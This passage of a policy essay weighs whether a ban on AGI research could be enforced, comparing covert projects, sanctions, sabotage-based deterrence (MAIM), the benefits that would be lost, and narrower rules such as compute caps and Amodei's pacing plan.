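Stopping most projects would still help. Suppose 20 projects each have an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 12%. If a ban stops 18 of them, the chance that the other two both fail is 81%.

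A ban would mainly stop people who obey the law, and they probably include the most careful developers. A secret laboratory would have no outside evaluators, could not easily ask for help with a safety problem, and would have good reason to hurry.

Suppose that without a ban, a careful company is certain to build superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of disaster. With a ban, only a secret project can build it, with a 50% chance of disaster. The ban then reduces the danger only if the secret project has less than a 20% chance of succeeding before the ban ends. If the careful company's risk were 40%, the ban would help as long as the secret project's chance of success was below 80%. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses 40% as an example of the risk the United States might achieve with good domestic regulation, compared with 75%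 at full speed. People who think the leading companies would be safer than that have more reason to worry about driving the work underground.

A similar problem arises between countries. Koonin expects open societies to comply more visibly than closed ones. A partly obeyed ban would make the problem worse, because each government would know that some cheating was going on but not how much of it the other was doing.

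The AI Futures Project points out that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American models, so they would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. The effect might be fairly large at first. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei thinks American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If the Americans stopped, Chinese companies would run out of new American work to copy within about a year. They would then have to make their own advances, probably more slowly, but they could still take the lead.

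### What governments could do about a violation

Most proposals begin with economic pressure. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* (Leahy and Alfour, 2026) sets out the position of ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British bill. Leahy and Alfour suggest export controls on countries that build data centres above a certain size, and possible sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that automate too much of their economy or build general-purpose AI into their military command systems. Leahy and Alfour add that states have a right to defend themselves against any country that pursues superintelligence.

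Economic pressure works slowly. Koonin writes that nuclear non-proliferation succeeded only where the United States and its allies were willing to keep up pressure on particular states. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of sanctions. A government with enough chips could finish a forbidden training run long before an embargo did much damage.

Other governments might therefore try to stop the project directly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and corrupting a rival's models to destroying data centres or the supply of chips. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American cyberattacks on North Korea's nuclear programme, and joint American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. The best-known attack on Iran, Stuxnet, probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges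 around 2009, but Iran soon replaced them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from building superintelligence. It argues that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it could dominate everyone else. States will therefore disable projects that threaten them, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM does not need a treaty, so it could either back up a ban or replace one.

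The payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how reliable the threat of sabotage would have to be. Complying brought 4 and cheating on an honest partner brought 6. If successful sabotage leaves the cheater with 1, the same as an open race, cheating is worse than complying only when sabotage has more than a 40% chance of success. To succeed, the rival has to find the project in time, be willing to attack and do enough damage. If the chances of these are 80%, 70% and 70%, sabotage succeeds only 39% of the time.

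The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that governments would find the threat convincing. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, he argues that for the threat to work, a government has to believe that its rival takes superintelligence seriously and will try to stop it, and that the attempt will either succeed or lead to total war. The rival might fail to recognise what was happening, or decide not to risk a war. He notes that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would do enough to stop it from getting the bomb, and that it is much easier to tell when a country has a nuclear weapon than when it is close to superintelligence.

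He also thinks sabotage might cause a delay of only a few months, and that it will become harder as AI does more of the work and checks it for errors. Missiles would do more lasting damage but could start a full-scale war, possibly a nuclear one. Supporters of MAIM suggest limiting this danger by building data centres far from cities and agreeing in advance which projects would count as threatening.

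A government could also attack a harmless project by mistake, or make its rival more determined. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its secret uranium programme, which inspectors uncovered ten years later.

*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence risks escalation and expects deterrence to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what rivals can build. But it argues that an open race would also raise the risk of escalation, while deterrence would at least leave more time for safety research. This seems right as a comparison with racing, but it gives less support to a ban on research, because a few people working with 16 chips would not be an obvious target for sabotage. Deterrence can protect a limit on large training runs for as long as dangerous systems need them.

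### What a ban would give up

Unlike murder laws, which take almost nothing away from honest people, a ban on AGI research could deprive them of a great deal. In response to the Sanders–Casar bill, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, listed faster medical breakthroughs, scientific progress, higher productivity and lower living costs among the benefits of more capable AI. He argues that the benefits are already tangible, while many of the worst risks are speculative.

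Koonin thinks no administration could indefinitely sustain a policy of giving up better AI, because the country would also be giving up better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons lost very little that their citizens wanted. He does not expect public hostility to AI to help, because most of it is about uses such as hiring and policing, not about whether the United States should develop AI.

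Even people who want to slow down take these losses seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt this last point.

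About 60 million people die each year. If AGI prevented a quarter of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, a ten-year delay would mean roughly 150 million deaths that AGI could have prevented, a little under 2% of the people alive today. If the only alternative outcome were human extinction, the delay would still save more lives than it lost as long as it cut the chance of extinction by about two percentage points.

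The figure of a quarter is invented, and a realistic estimate would probably be lower for the first few years, because new drugs need trials and factories. MIRI's draft would also let hospitals keep using today's AI and would exempt research on medical applications. So for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% or more, the lost benefits are a weak objection to a ban that works. They are a stronger objection to a partly obeyed ban, because researchers who complied would give up the benefits immediately while secret projects would still pose some of the danger. Someone who shares Castro's view of the risks would not accept even a short delay.

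### How narrower rules compare

Several proposals would forbid less than a ban on AGI research. The table applies three tests that a research ban has trouble meeting: whether it is clear what the rule forbids, whether people have reason to obey it, and whether others can detect violations.

| Rule | Clear line? | Reason to comply? | Means of detection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AGI research | No | Mainly fear of AGI or of prison | Poor for small experiments |
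| Cap on large training runs | Yes, a number of operations | Stronger, since most research stays legal | Good for large sites |
| ControlAI's ban on superintelligence | No | Strong for leaders who think nobody could control it | Indirect, through chips and existing models |
| Amodei's plan | Partly | Strong for companies if it binds their rivals too | Good inside known companies |
| Koonin's programme | Mostly | Strong, because it costs little | Good at home, limited abroad |

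A cap on large training runs does best on these tests, though better algorithms would gradually weaken it. The AI Futures Project suggests a stopgap that needs no threshold. Frontier companies could use their chips only to run models for outside customers, and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors would have little to interpret, and the companies would keep most of their income. But their staff could still look for more efficient ways to run models, and the companies could store data for use after the rule ended.

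In a longer-lasting version, a company would use at least 70% of its computing for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Most reviewers can't tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so to avoid arguments, auditors would mostly check that the company had published the code and results. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to share the benefits with its competitors. However, people working on secret projects could also read the published results.

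ControlAI would ban only superintelligence, and would regulate and monitor its precursors, such as chips, techniques and current AI systems. Leahy and Alfour want the international rules to take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to hold back alone. They oppose an American ban on new data centres for the same reason. States would have more reason to agree to this than to a research ban, because they could keep the AI that their armies and businesses find useful. But Leahy and Alfour define superintelligence as AI that can "outsmart, outdo and outcompete" humanity, and nobody can test for that safely. A laboratory could also get very close to superintelligence without breaking the law.

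The plan therefore depends on monitoring the chips. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), the head of ControlAI argues that this is possible now, but warns that better algorithms and chips could make it impossible within a few years. This is a serious problem because the plan does not ban research on algorithms or chips.

Amodei's plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh summarises it, they would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government or licensed outside testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. They also could not train or deploy models above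 certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had kept pace.

A waiting period sets a clearer line than a research ban because auditors can check when training ended. They would still have to decide whether a model was "significantly" more capable and whether a particular use counted as AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees it as a small first step. The company can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait.

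The gain in time would be small. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of making companies wait before using a newly trained AI model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much stricter version, in which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

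In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that this would be enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without falling behind.

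Koonin would give up trying to slow AI. American laboratories would keep detailed records of what their models can do, how the models are tested and what went wrong, and a government body could read these records in confidence. The government would protect power grids and other infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, help keep the United States ahead in AI, and pay for research into how models work, which might make later rules easier to verify. Internationally, he would seek narrow agreements on uses with few benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the computers that control nuclear forces.

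Most of this is cheap and enforceable, and governments could do it whether or not they wanted a ban. Better defences would help a great deal against criminals who use AI to attack hospitals or power grids, but probably very little against a superintelligence that nobody could control. Keeping the United States ahead in AI might bring such a system sooner.
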